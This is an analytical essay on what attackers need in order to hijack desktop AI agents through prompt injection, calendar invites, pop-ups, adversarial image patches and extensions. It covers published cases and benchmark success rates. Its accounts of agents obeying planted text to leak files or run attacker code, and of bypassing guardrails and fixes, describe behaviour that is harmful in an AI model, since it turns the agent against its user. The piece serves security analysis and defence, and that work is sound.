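# What an attacker needs to exploit an AI agent that controls a personal computer

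## What is a desktop agent, and what does a threat model say about it?

A desktop agent is an AI system that acts on a user's computer by clicking, typing, handling files or running commands. The user describes a task in ordinary language. A language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses each action, and a program on the computer carries it out with the user's permissions. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub all offered such agents.

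An agent that can operate a computer as its user does is also useful to an attacker who wants to operate that computer in the user's place. Published attacks vary enormously in what the attacker needs beforehand. Some need only a paragraph of text on a web page that the agent will visit. Others start from malicious software already running on the victim's machine, and in those cases it is unclear what the agent adds. An attack's prerequisites are the conditions that must be true before it can work, and it is hard to judge how dangerous desktop agents are without knowing them.

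### How the agent works

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces an example in which the user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The agent's program first assembles a text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (here a weather service and a spreadsheet writer) and whatever the agent has stored about the user, such as where she lives. It adds her request at the end and sends the text to the model. The model returns a short structured text that names the weather tool and specifies the place and dates. The program runs the tool, adds the forecast to the end of the text and sends everything to the model again. This time the model's reply names the spreadsheet writer. The program writes the file, adds the result to the text and sends it back to the model. This cycle continues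 until the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

The model itself never touches the computer. It produces text, and a fairly ordinary program turns that text into actions.

Many applications have no tool that the program can call, so the agent operates them through the screen. The program takes a screenshot, the model returns an action such as a click at given coordinates, the program passes the action to the operating system, and a new screenshot shows the result. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) divides this loop into five steps: perceive, combine with the task and its history, reason, act, and check the effect. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) divides the same loop into three.

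According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the company's agent first uses a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack) where one exists, then the browser, and the screen last, because it is slow and more error-prone. Besides taking screenshots, an agent can read a screen through the accessibility tree, a structured description of an application's contents that exists mainly for screen readers. OpenAI's agent does this, according to MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*.

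An agent's security depends partly on where its actions run. Anthropic runs the code and shell commands of a Cowork task on its own servers in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and networks a process can reach. When the task needs a local file or the user's browser, it goes through the desktop app. Anthropic says that no such sandbox separates Claude from the user's applications when Claude controls the screen. OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains that on a Mac, the user grants one system permission for the agent to see the screen and another for it to click and type, then approves applications one by one. If the user approves the browser, the agent can act on pages where the user is already signed in, and the website may well treat the agent's clicks as the user's.

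Quite a few products work this way at the end of 2026. Anthropic announced screen control for Claude in March and brought it to Windows on 3 April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). Menow's *Claude peut cliquer dans vos logiciels* reports that customers on the Team and Enterprise plans have had a beta version since 20 November, though it stays off until someone in charge turns it on. OpenAI's Codex, an agent for programmers, could operate Mac applications from April, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows* covered the Windows version at the end of May. Codex now shares a desktop app with ChatGPT and Work, a mode that can also use local apps and files, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*.

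Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* introduced the same ability in the Gemini app, and The News' *Google adds AI-powered computer use to Gemini app on macOS* reports that only paying subscribers in the United States can use it. GitHub (2026) added the ability to its Copilot assistant on 1 October, as a public preview for macOS and Windows. The code editor Cursor can also click and type in any graphical application on the programmer's machine, according to *Cursor peut désormais contrôler votre ordinateur*. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install themselves and extend with add-ons from strangers. It appeared in November 2025, and Pirch and colleagues note that by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

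OpenAI discontinued its Atlas browser in July 2026 after ten months (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*). Anthropic's Claude Duet also falls outside the definition, because it does not control the user's own computer. It runs on a virtual machine with its own browser, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*.

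### Why a web page can pass for the user

Go back to the weather errand and look at what the model receives. Pirch and colleagues write the loop as an algorithm around a list of messages, M. At the start

M = [p_s, p_u]

where p_s is the block of standing instructions and p_u is the user's request. Each round computes

x = LLM(M)

and appends x to M. If x calls a tool, the program runs the tool and appends its output to M as well. The next action therefore depends on everything in the list, and by the second round the list holds a forecast that came off the internet. Nothing in the formula reserves the setting of goals to p_u. Developers can write into p_s that the model should ignore orders it finds in web pages, and they can train it to do so, but then it is the model that decides, every time, whether a given sentence is an order or just part of the page. Pirch and colleagues make the same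 point about the agents they examined: only the model applies the written guidance, so later text can override it.

This arrangement permits an attack called prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Suppose the forecast page also included an instruction for any visiting assistant to upload the user's documents folder before continuing. A spreadsheet that imported the page would put that instruction in a cell, and an agent that read the cell might upload the folder.

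*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the stream that reaches the model "mixed-trust". It can contain the user's wishes, harmless bits of interface, retrieved documents, deceptive prompts and the output of a tool that an attacker controls, all at once. Jones and colleagues point out that a tooltip or banner in a screenshot can also carry an instruction. The model reads it from the image, so a filter on incoming text misses it. In Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic keeps the terminal window out of the screenshots so that words printed there cannot get back to the model.

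Keeping text from different sources apart resembles a problem that operating systems solved decades ago by giving each running program its own memory. Pirch and colleagues looked for an equivalent in OpenClaw and three similar agents and found none. They think an agent could give each tool a fresh, narrow context and label each piece of text with its source. That would help, but I doubt it could solve the problem completely, because an agent that handles an email has to let the email influence what it does. Pirch and colleagues do not expect anyone to build an injection-proof model in the foreseeable future, and they treat the model as a component that an attacker may already have compromised.

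All this makes injection possible. How often it succeeds has to be measured, and how much harm it does depends on the program around the model. Chen and colleagues distinguish the action the model selects from the permission the system finally exercises. For example, a request to upload a folder fails if the program cannot open the folder. Anthropic similarly tells users that the damage depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and what it is allowed to do.

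### What goes into a threat model

In a threat model, security researchers specify who the attacker is, what they can do, what they know, what they want, and what the analysis assumes is safe. Without these details, a headline like "Researchers hijack AI agent" could refer to an attacker who only controls a web page or one who has physical possession of the laptop. A threat model for a desktop agent should also cover what the user does, since some attacks need the user to click or approve something, while others require only normal use of the agent.

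The threat models of Jones and colleagues and of Xu concern the same kind of agent and could hardly be further apart.

| | Jones and colleagues | Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Content only: web pages, linked files, on-screen elements, output from outside tools | Any code, running with the user's ordinary rights in the same desktop session |
| Attacker's knowledge | No explicit assumption | No explicit assumption, though one attack depends on where the model will click |
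| Attacker's goal | Actions without confirmation, payments, false entries in the agent's memory, stolen data, code of the attacker's own | A click or keystroke that lands on something the attacker controls |
| User's part | Stays signed in; gives no fresh login between tasks | May have installed a malicious app or browser extension, or clicked on malware |
| Taken to be safe | The agent's platform and the model's internals | The agent's code, its standing instructions, its connection to the model |

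Jones and colleagues mainly tested Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that worked in a sandboxed browser. Their attacker publishes a web page, which anybody can do, so this is the attacker most people should worry about. But their threat model makes a large assumption in the attacker's favour, that the agent's existing defences are rules of thumb that fail once the model is misled. Their results therefore show more about what can happen after the model is tricked than about how hard it is to trick.

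Xu describes the attacker as "unprivileged", which is technically correct because the attacker has no administrator rights. The word is a little misleading, though, since a program that runs with the user's rights can usually read the user's files without an agent. The threat from such an attacker should therefore be measured by the added risk, meaning the harm they can do through the agent beyond what the same access would allow without it. Unlike injection, Xu's attacks change the screen in the seconds between the screenshot and the click, so they can work even when the model has reasoned correctly, and training models to spot injected instructions would not stop them.

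The people who write a threat model choose its assumptions, and they often have a stake in the results. Many of the known attacks on desktop agents were published by firms that sell security products, and alarming demonstrations help advertise those products. The replies come from firms that sell the agents, which have an interest in attributing the findings to user settings. Jones and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells both security products and agents. These interests don't make anyone's results false, but they are a reason to check what an attack requires before considering the headline claim.

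### Five levels of access

Attackers can start from very different places. Roughly in order of how much they already have:

1. Content that the agent reads. The attacker writes a web page, an email or a document and waits for an agent to come across it.
2. An action by the user. The attacker also needs her to do something, such as follow a link, open a file or say yes to an approval prompt (a dialog in which the user must allow an action before the agent takes it). If a single click is enough, the attack is one-click; a zero-click attack needs nothing beyond normal use of the agent.
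3. An account, a browser extension or a network path. Here the attacker has a foothold, some code or control on the victim's side before touching the agent, but it lies in her accounts, inside her browser or on the connection.
4. Code on the machine, running with the user's ordinary rights. This is where Xu's attacker begins.
5. Physical or administrator control. The attacker has the computer in hand, or has full rights over it, and can alter the agent itself.

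The levels describe where an attacker starts. An attack from the first level can end at the fourth, because one of the goals that Jones and colleagues list is to run the attacker's own code.

The levels are also less distinct than a numbered list suggests. Xu counts a malicious browser extension as a way to get code onto the desktop, but an extension normally stays inside the browser and cannot put its own window over other applications, so it is one level lower here. The line between the fourth and fifth levels is blurred too, because OpenClaw and similar agents keep their standing instructions in plain text files, which a program with the user's rights could presumably edit. Xu's threat model assumes that the attacker leaves these instructions alone, but a real attacker might change them.

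At every level, the attacker also needs knowledge that access does not automatically provide, including knowledge of the model. In one of Xu's experiments, a hidden window popped up over the spot where Claude Opus 4.6 was about to click an order button, and it caught the click in all 45 trials. The same window caught 57.8% of GPT-4o's clicks and none of Qwen3.6-plus's, because those models aimed slightly lower on the screen. Xu expects that an attacker who had studied each model's aim would catch nearly 100% of clicks, which is a plausible prediction but not a measured result.

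The other part concerns the victim's settings. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the agent's source code and its default configuration, including file locations and tool names. This is reasonable for open-source software, which anyone can download, and an attacker can subscribe to a commercial agent and practise on it. Neither route reveals which applications a particular user has approved, which ones she has told the agent never to ask about again, or which services she has connected. An injected instruction to forward her Slack messages through the Slack connector fails if she never set one up. An attacker who writes to a million people can accept that, because some of them will have set it up, but one who targets a particular person has to find out first or guess.

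## Can text or images that the agent reads be enough?

Text or images that the agent reads are sometimes enough. Researchers who controlled only a calendar invitation and a web page got an agent to open private files on a computer and send their contents away. Others have used a forum comment or a chat message to get agents to delete files or stop services. These attacks worked only if the victim happened to give the agent a suitable task and had something worth attacking within its reach. Success rates also vary greatly between models, and the newest models resist planted instructions much better than those of 2024 and 2025 did.

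### How a calendar invitation reached private files

Comet is a browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. In March 2026 the security firm Zenity (2026) announced a family of attacks on such browsers, which it calls PleaseFix. The attack in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* matters most here because it reached files on the user's disk from the web.

An ordinary browser can show the files and folders on your computer if you type an address that begins with file://. This is harmless as long as only the person at the keyboard can do it, but Comet's agent could do it too. Zenity Labs first confirmed that the agent would browse local folders when the user asked, then looked for a way to make it do so when the user had asked for something else.

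The attacker sends the victim an invitation to a job interview, with plausible names, an agenda and a time. The text meant for the agent sits below a long run of blank lines, so anyone who glances at the event sees nothing odd. This text includes a fake button, written the way Comet represents real buttons on a page, whose label directs the agent to an outside website to accept the meeting. Below the button is a note in the format Comet uses for its internal reminders to the model. According to the note, the normal "Yes" button is broken, accepting the meeting involves opening links and files, and the agent should follow the instructions on the website.

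The user now asks Comet to accept the meeting and does nothing else, which is why Zenity Labs calls the attack zero-click. Comet reads the whole event, including the part she never scrolled to, and opens the attacker's site. Because the fake button contains the word "background", the site loads out of sight while the calendar stays on screen.

The site has a real button labelled "Accept the meeting", which leads to a file:// address. The instructions present the task as a treasure hunt in which the agent must look through the folders, find a particular file and work out a "code" from its contents. They avoid words like "password". They are written in Hebrew because Zenity Labs had found that changing the language helped get past Comet's guardrails.

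Getting the data out is easy. The agent puts the "code" into a web address on the attacker's server and visits it. A browser sends the address to the server to load a page, so the attacker only has to read the server's log. Comet warned the user after the data was sent in one version of the attack, and gave no warning in the version that ran entirely in the background.

Zenity Labs reported the problem on 22 October 2025. Perplexity rated it critical and issued a fix on 23 January 2026 that barred the agent from file:// addresses. Four days later Zenity Labs got around the fix by putting "view-source:", a prefix that displays a page's code, before the same address. Perplexity closed that gap on 11 February, and Zenity Labs confirmed two days later that the attack no longer worked. The agent can no longer open local files in Comet, whatever it has read, though the user still can. Perplexity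 also tightened the agent's confirmation requirements for sensitive actions, which Zenity Labs regards as the weaker of the two changes.

Blocking file:// addresses protects the disk, but the model can still mistake text in an invitation for instructions, and a hijacked agent could presumably still misuse websites where the user is signed in. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes a second PleaseFix attack, in which the agent stole credentials from a password manager that the user had allowed it to use.

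Zenity Labs gives no success rate for the file attack, so it is unclear how often it would have worked on real people. The stolen file held dummy credentials that the researchers had put there themselves. They set up two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and kept rewriting the invitation until it worked with a wide range of ordinary requests. They knew the format of Comet's reminders because they had extracted its standing instructions. Anyone who can install Comet could have done the same, without access to the victim's computer. The victim had to use Comet, ask it to deal with the invitation and keep a file worth stealing. The security firm LayerX also started from a calendar event, but its attack depended on which extensions the user had installed.

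### Forum comments, chat messages and shared files

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measures how often planted text works. Its test system connects a virtual Ubuntu computer to copies of three web services: a file-sharing site, a forum like Reddit and a workplace chat like Slack. The paper assumes a very weak attacker, who can write only where any user of the site could and cannot see the user's request to the agent or change the agent's instructions.

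The test has 864 cases. It pairs each of nine ordinary tasks, such as installing an unfamiliar program with instructions from the web, with each of 24 harmful goals, such as copying private files to the attacker, deleting system files or stopping a service. Each of the 216 pairings has four versions, because the user's request can be vague or specific and the attacker can write in plain language or in code. The planted text always begins with a statement in capitals that the agent must first carry out the harmful step, followed by a false explanation that the installation requires it, and then the genuine instructions. The attacker cannot rewrite the text if it fails.

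The recipe only makes sense if the attacker has guessed what the user wants. Liao and colleagues deliberately tested cases where the guess was correct. In these cases, a user who wants to install a program sends the agent to a page where someone has planted false installation steps for it. The results therefore apply to agents that arrive at a poisoned page with the matching task, and do not measure how often that happens.

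Under these conditions, GPT-4o carried out the attack in 66.2% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer-use tools in 42.9%, and OpenAI's Operator in 7.6%. Liao and colleagues ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. Operator's rate was low mainly because it asked the user before taking risky steps, and they assumed the user would refuse the harmful step. When they let Operator proceed as if the user had approved everything, its rate rose to 30.9%.

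The agents tried to obey far more often than they succeeded. GPT-4o attempted the harmful goal in 92.5% of cases. Theft was the hardest goal to complete. No agent got a file out through the forum or the file-sharing site, although GPT-4o tried in 88% of the forum cases and 73% of the file-sharing cases. Deleting a system folder takes one command, whereas stealing a file means finding it, copying its contents and posting them somewhere. The Comet attack avoided this difficulty because loading a web page was enough to send the data. The agents' clumsiness is a poor defence because their makers are working hard to reduce it.

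All these rates come from tests that started the agent on the page containing the planted text. Liao and colleagues did this because GPT-4o often failed to find the right page, and a run in which the agent never sees the attack doesn't show that it can resist it. For 50 cases, they also had the agents start at the beginning of the task and navigate to the page themselves.

| Agent, on the same 50 cases | Starting at the planted text | Finding its own way there |
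|---|---|---|
| Operator, with its checks | 46% | 10% |
| Operator, with every check approved | 94% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% |

Much of the difference between the columns comes from agents that got lost or could not finish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, did not reach the planted text in 15 of the 50 cases. Newer models navigate better, and for a while this made them easier to exploit. Claude Opus 4.5 got lost only twice and carried out the attack in 38 of the 46 cases counted, or 83%. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached the text in all 50 cases, recognised it as an attack in 25 and carried out the harmful goal in the other 25.

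Liao and colleagues picked these 50 cases because they had fooled the earlier agents most often, as the 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reflects. The rise from 42.9% on the full set to 83% here therefore doesn't show that Claude's resistance halved, since the two figures come from different cases and different starting points.

Agents followed planted instructions less often when the user's request was specific. They followed them most often in the workplace chat. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a public comment, and that sending data is more natural in a chat. The best filter for detecting planted instructions caught only 30% of the 50 hard cases.

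### Pop-ups and messages on the screen

In 2024 Zhang, Yu and Yang added pop-ups to the screens of several agents, and the agents clicked on them 86% of the time on average. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out that this high rate depended on inside knowledge that an ordinary attacker would lack, and that the experiment ended with the click. Clicking on a pop-up is a mistake, but it does not by itself leak or delete anything.

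Cao and colleagues tested whether the attack leads to actual damage. They made working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client, and prepared 306 cases in which a visible message or pop-up tells the agent to do something like upload a private document. A person would notice most of these messages at once, so the test assumes the user has handed over the task and is not watching. The attacker doesn't know the user's request or which model runs the agent, and the text doesn't change in response to what the agent does.

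Claude 3.7 Sonnet with full access to the computer completed the harmful task in 46.2% of cases on Messenger, 37.2% in email, 36.7% on Booking.com, 31.7% on Amazon and 16.7% on the BBC site. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 51.3% on Messenger but never completed the harmful task on the BBC site. These rates are averages over three runs, which is a stricter measure than counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in three runs. Three language models judged the outcomes by majority vote, and their verdicts on completed attacks matched those of human judges 95% of the time.

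Agents confined to a browser were much more vulnerable. With Browser Use, an open-source framework for such agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed every attack on Amazon, and GPT-5 completed 96.5%. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the defences in Anthropic's own framework, which Browser Use lacks. They may well be right, but the comparison can't confirm it because the two groups of agents also faced different cases.

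The access an attacker needs differs among the five platforms. Anyone can send an email or a message, but a reader of the BBC's website cannot make a pop-up appear on it. Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker could buy advertising or use pages he legitimately controls, such as his own shop on Amazon. Liao and colleagues left pop-ups out of their test because they considered that much control over a page unrealistic. For an attacker who can only write text, the relevant results are those for Messenger and email, the platforms where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst.

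How often an agent attempts the attacker's task can depend heavily on what the user asked it to do. When Cao and colleagues asked a browser agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro to reply to harmless emails, it attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases. When they asked it to summarise the emails instead, the rate was 16.7%. An agent already writing and sending messages apparently treats one more message as part of the job. An attacker who can guess the user's request therefore has a large advantage, even if he knows nothing about the model.

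### What knowledge of the model adds

A picture can carry an attack in two very different ways. The first is through words in the picture. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from that of *Securing Computer-Use Agents*) gives the example of an image with an instruction worked into it. The agent reads the instruction and sends the attacker the Wi-Fi passwords saved on a Windows machine. The attacker needs no more knowledge of the model for this than for putting an instruction in an email.

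The other way is to adjust the pixels until the picture itself steers the model, without any readable instruction. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, did this with a patch of 700 by 500 pixels on a web page. They started from an ordinary image and searched for a change δ that solves

minimise the average of L(m(i ⊕ δ), s\*), with |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

Here i is a screenshot, i ⊕ δ is the same screenshot with the altered patch at a fixed position, and m is the model. The target s\* is text that the agent's program would run as a command, and L measures how far the model's output is from that target. The limit ε lets each pixel value differ from the original by at most about 32 of 256 brightness levels, so the patch can still pass for normal web content. The computer makes thousands of small changes to the patch, each in the direction that brings the output closer to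 the command.

To find that direction, the attacker has to calculate how the output responds to every pixel, which requires the model's internal weights. That is a much bigger requirement than having a web page. Liu and colleagues used five models whose weights anyone can download and trained a separate patch on each model they attacked. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their main models, and the experiment doesn't show that a patch trained on one model would work on another.

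Even with the weights, most attacks failed. Across 600 cases, the patch got the model to produce the target text 84.5% of the time. The program around the model accepted the output as the intended action in 47.0% of cases, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%. Against Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the attack succeeded in 55.8% of cases. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was trained specifically to operate screens, produced the target text every time but never did any damage, because it then got lost or clicked on the wrong things.

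The patch was also fragile. It produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at the position for which Liu and colleagues had trained it, but in none of 96 trials at eight other positions on the page. A user with a different window size or zoom level might well be safe by accident. The ordinary tasks in this test also all required the agent to open a terminal, which is one of the steps needed to run the attacker's command.

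An attacker who writes plain text needs far less. The method in RedTeamCUA worked on models from two companies without any adjustment. Chen and colleagues developed their DTap attacks by trial and error on a stand-in agent, then tried them on others. The attacks succeeded in 55.7% of cases against agents built with Google's development kit, and in just over 25% against Claude Code, the most resistant agent tested. Those rates overstate what an attacker who can only publish content would achieve, because they include attacks through tampered tools and add-ons, which succeeded more often than text planted in an email or on a page.

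An attacker without access to the model's weights can still do better than blind guessing. They can practice, as Zenity Labs did, and learn what works without having to understand why.

### What the newest tests show

The makers now publish their own measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Several use attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents with planted content.

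OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test with 1,810 attacks from contests that Gray Swan held in the first quarter and in April 2026. The attacks cover coding, tool use and computer use, and their aims include stealing data, destroying it and moving money. With Astra's safeguards on, an attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The contests took place months before Astra's release, so the test measures resistance to known attacks, and attackers had no chance to adapt them to Astra.

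OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In the test with instructions hidden in outside content, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. But OpenAI uses the same approach to train its models, so they should be good at resisting this kind of attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

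Anthropic reported still lower rates for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, according to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). With 15 attempts, the rate was 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether extra safeguards were on.

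The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This is a very good result, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a low success rate. If the true rate were 1% per scenario, there would still be about a 27% chance of seeing no successes. The scenarios also cover only what the testers thought of, and real attackers will think of other things.

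An agent that controls the whole screen is probably harder to defend than any of this suggests. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Success became more likely with more attempts, whether the attacker reworded the text between them or only repeated it.

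Opus 5 and Astra are newer and should also resist attacks better when controlling a screen. But OpenAI's 8.5% is an average over coding, tool use and computer use, and the results for Opus 4.6 show that such an average can hide large differences between tasks. A model could resist every attack in coding and do quite badly in screen control, yet still have a combined figure low enough to reassure someone who only wants it to operate a desktop.

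### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Ranking all these numbers in one list would be misleading, because three groups of tests produced six very different rates for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The Gray Swan figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the browser figures are Anthropic's own.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the percentage counts | Rate |
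|---|---|---|
| RedTeamCUA, hardest cases | Cases that ended in the intended harm | 83% |
| Gray Swan, one attempt | Single strong attacks that got through | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan, ten attempts | At least one success in ten | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan, 100 attempts | At least one success in 100 | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model only | Share of all attacks that got through | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, improved safeguards | Share of all attacks that got through | 1.4% |

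The last three rows are the easiest to confuse. In Anthropic's browser test, the attacker could adapt and had 100 attempts in each environment, which sounds like the conditions behind the 63%, but Anthropic reported the share of all attacks that succeeded. An attacker who succeeded twice in 100 attempts would score 2% on that measure, even though he got what he wanted, and 100% on the "at least one success" measure.

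Nor can a reader convert one kind of figure into the other with a calculator. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the rest, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. It overestimates because the scenarios are not equally hard. Attacks succeed almost immediately in some scenarios but still fail after 100 attempts in others, where further attempts gain little. The mix of easy and hard scenarios depends on who designs the test.

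Tests with the same name can produce different results. On Gray Swan's benchmark, OpenAI reports 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, while Anthropic reports 20.0% for the same model and number of attempts. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks or different settings. The 7-point gap is nearly as large as Astra's 8.5% result.

Both companies tested Sol, which allows an indirect comparison of Astra and Opus 5. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's test, and Astra's was a little under a third of Sol's in OpenAI's. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, but only if the two tests were roughly the same, and their different results for Sol are a reason to doubt that. Comparisons within a single test are safer, and they show that Astra resists these attacks better than Sol and that Opus 5 resists them better than Opus 4.8.

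A limit of 15 attempts also matters less outside the laboratory, because an attacker can refine an invitation before sending it to a victim. Zenity Labs made its failed attempts on its own test accounts, where no victim would have noticed a series of strange invitations, and needed to send the finished one only once.

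## What must the user have installed, allowed and asked for?

An attack that needs no click can still depend on things the user did weeks earlier, such as installing an extension or turning off an approval prompt. In the best-known case, from February 2026, LayerX reported in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that an attacker could use a single calendar event to take over a computer running Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers. LayerX gave the flaw the highest possible severity score, and Anthropic declined to fix it. Both accepted that the attack works but disagreed about who is responsible for preventing it.

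### One calendar event and five conditions

TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* describes an attacker who creates an event called "Task Management" and invites the victim so that it appears in her calendar. The event contains instructions to download a code project and then build it, and none of the text is disguised or hidden. Building a project runs commands that its author wrote, so the attacker now controls what happens on the computer.

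The user asks Claude to check her latest events and "take care of it". Claude reads the event, treats it as a task she wants done and looks for a tool that can do it. In LayerX's demonstration that tool was Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands. No dialog appears. LayerX says extensions run with "full system privileges", but Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* says more exactly that they have the permissions of whoever is running Claude Desktop. An extension can still read her files and run programs with those permissions.

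Geordie AI, which sells tools for supervising agents, also lists what must be in place before an attack. Claude Desktop cannot run code by default.

| Condition | Who controls it | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Claude can read the user's calendar | The user | The connector comes with the app but is off until she enables it and signs in to Google |
| An extension can run commands | The user | She installs it separately |
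| The extension may run without asking | The user | She grants this permission, according to Anthropic |
| Claude gets a request to act on her events | The user | She words it loosely enough to cover almost anything |
| The model treats the event as a task | Partly the attacker, through the wording; partly Anthropic, through training | It happens, or fails to, on each attempt |

The attacker supplies only the event. He cannot bring about any of the first four conditions and has only some influence over the fifth. "Zero-click" is still a fair label, since the user only uses her agent normally on the day of the attack, but it omits everything she did before then.

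A broad request can leave an agent more exposed to attack. In Cao and colleagues' test, an agent was highly exposed when asked to reply to emails, and "Take care of it" invites even more action than that. Claude would have had much less reason to build software if the user had only asked what time her first meeting was.

LayerX writes that the event triggers the attack "reliably" but gives no success rate and does not name the model, so it is hard to say how often the model would comply. Newer models resist planted instructions better, as their makers' tests show, but those tests mostly involve text that someone wrote to hijack an agent. This event reads like an ordinary entry on a programmer's to-do list, so a model trained to spot attacks would find little in it that looks like one.

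### What LayerX and Anthropic disagree about

LayerX blames the way Claude combines tools. A calendar is a low-risk source that strangers can write to, while a tool that runs commands is extremely high-risk. Nothing in the program stops Claude from passing text from the calendar to the command tool. LayerX argues that Claude should never do this without the user's informed consent, given "at minimum once", and advises against using MCP connectors at all on systems where security matters.

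Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company describes these extensions as local development tools that users choose, configure and give permissions to. It said the attack requires a user who has "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts", and that people should be as careful with them as with any third-party software. In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), a spokesperson said that the user's configuration and the computer's existing security controls define the security boundary. She also said that prompt injection affects all language models and that Anthropic is working on it.

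The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reports a different reason from LayerX, which says that Anthropic regards the free combination of tools as intended behaviour and that restricting it would make the agent less useful. This reason is about design, while Anthropic's public statements are about consent, so someone could accept one and reject the other.

Whether Claude Desktop asks for permission before running a newly installed Desktop Commander could decide much of the dispute. Anthropic says the user must have allowed the tool to run without prompts. LayerX says no prompt appeared, and doesn't mention having allowed this in advance. If the app never asks by default, Anthropic's main defence fails. If LayerX had told the app to stop asking, its own settings explain the missing prompt. Geordie AI, like Anthropic, counts granting permissions among the steps, but doesn't report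 repeating the attack.

LayerX's comparison of Claude with its competitors was less well supported. Its researcher Roy Paz told CSO Online that Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot ask for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. His colleague Eyal Arazi said that hijacking a browser agent doesn't give access to the files on the computer. A few weeks later Zenity Labs published an attack in which Comet read local files without being asked to, which contradicted both claims. LayerX still had reason to worry about Claude in particular, because Claude could run commands, which is a greater power than reading files. But Claude was not the only agent that lacked a firm boundary.

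### How many people have this set-up?

LayerX reports more than 10,000 affected users and 50 affected extensions, but doesn't explain how it counted. If the user figure covers everyone who had installed one of those extensions, fewer people were open to the attack, because some would not have connected a calendar and others would have kept their prompts on. Nobody has published the share of users who met all the conditions.

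Multiplying separate guesses for each condition would probably underestimate how many users meet all of them, because the conditions tend to occur together. People who install a tool that runs commands want to hand work over to an agent, so they are also more likely to connect their calendars and to get tired of approving every step. Many of them will be programmers, whose machines often hold passwords and keys for other systems. The set-up may therefore be fairly common among the users most worth attacking, even if it is rare among Claude users overall.

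Udo Schneider of the security firm Trend Micro gave The Decoder a rule of thumb for recognising risky set-ups. An agent should use only two of these four capabilities at a time: communicating with the outside world, reaching sensitive data, processing untrusted content and keeping long-term storage. The calendar set-up has at least the first three. Schneider says agents in practice often have all four because that makes them more powerful.

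### Is permission for a tool also permission for a stranger?

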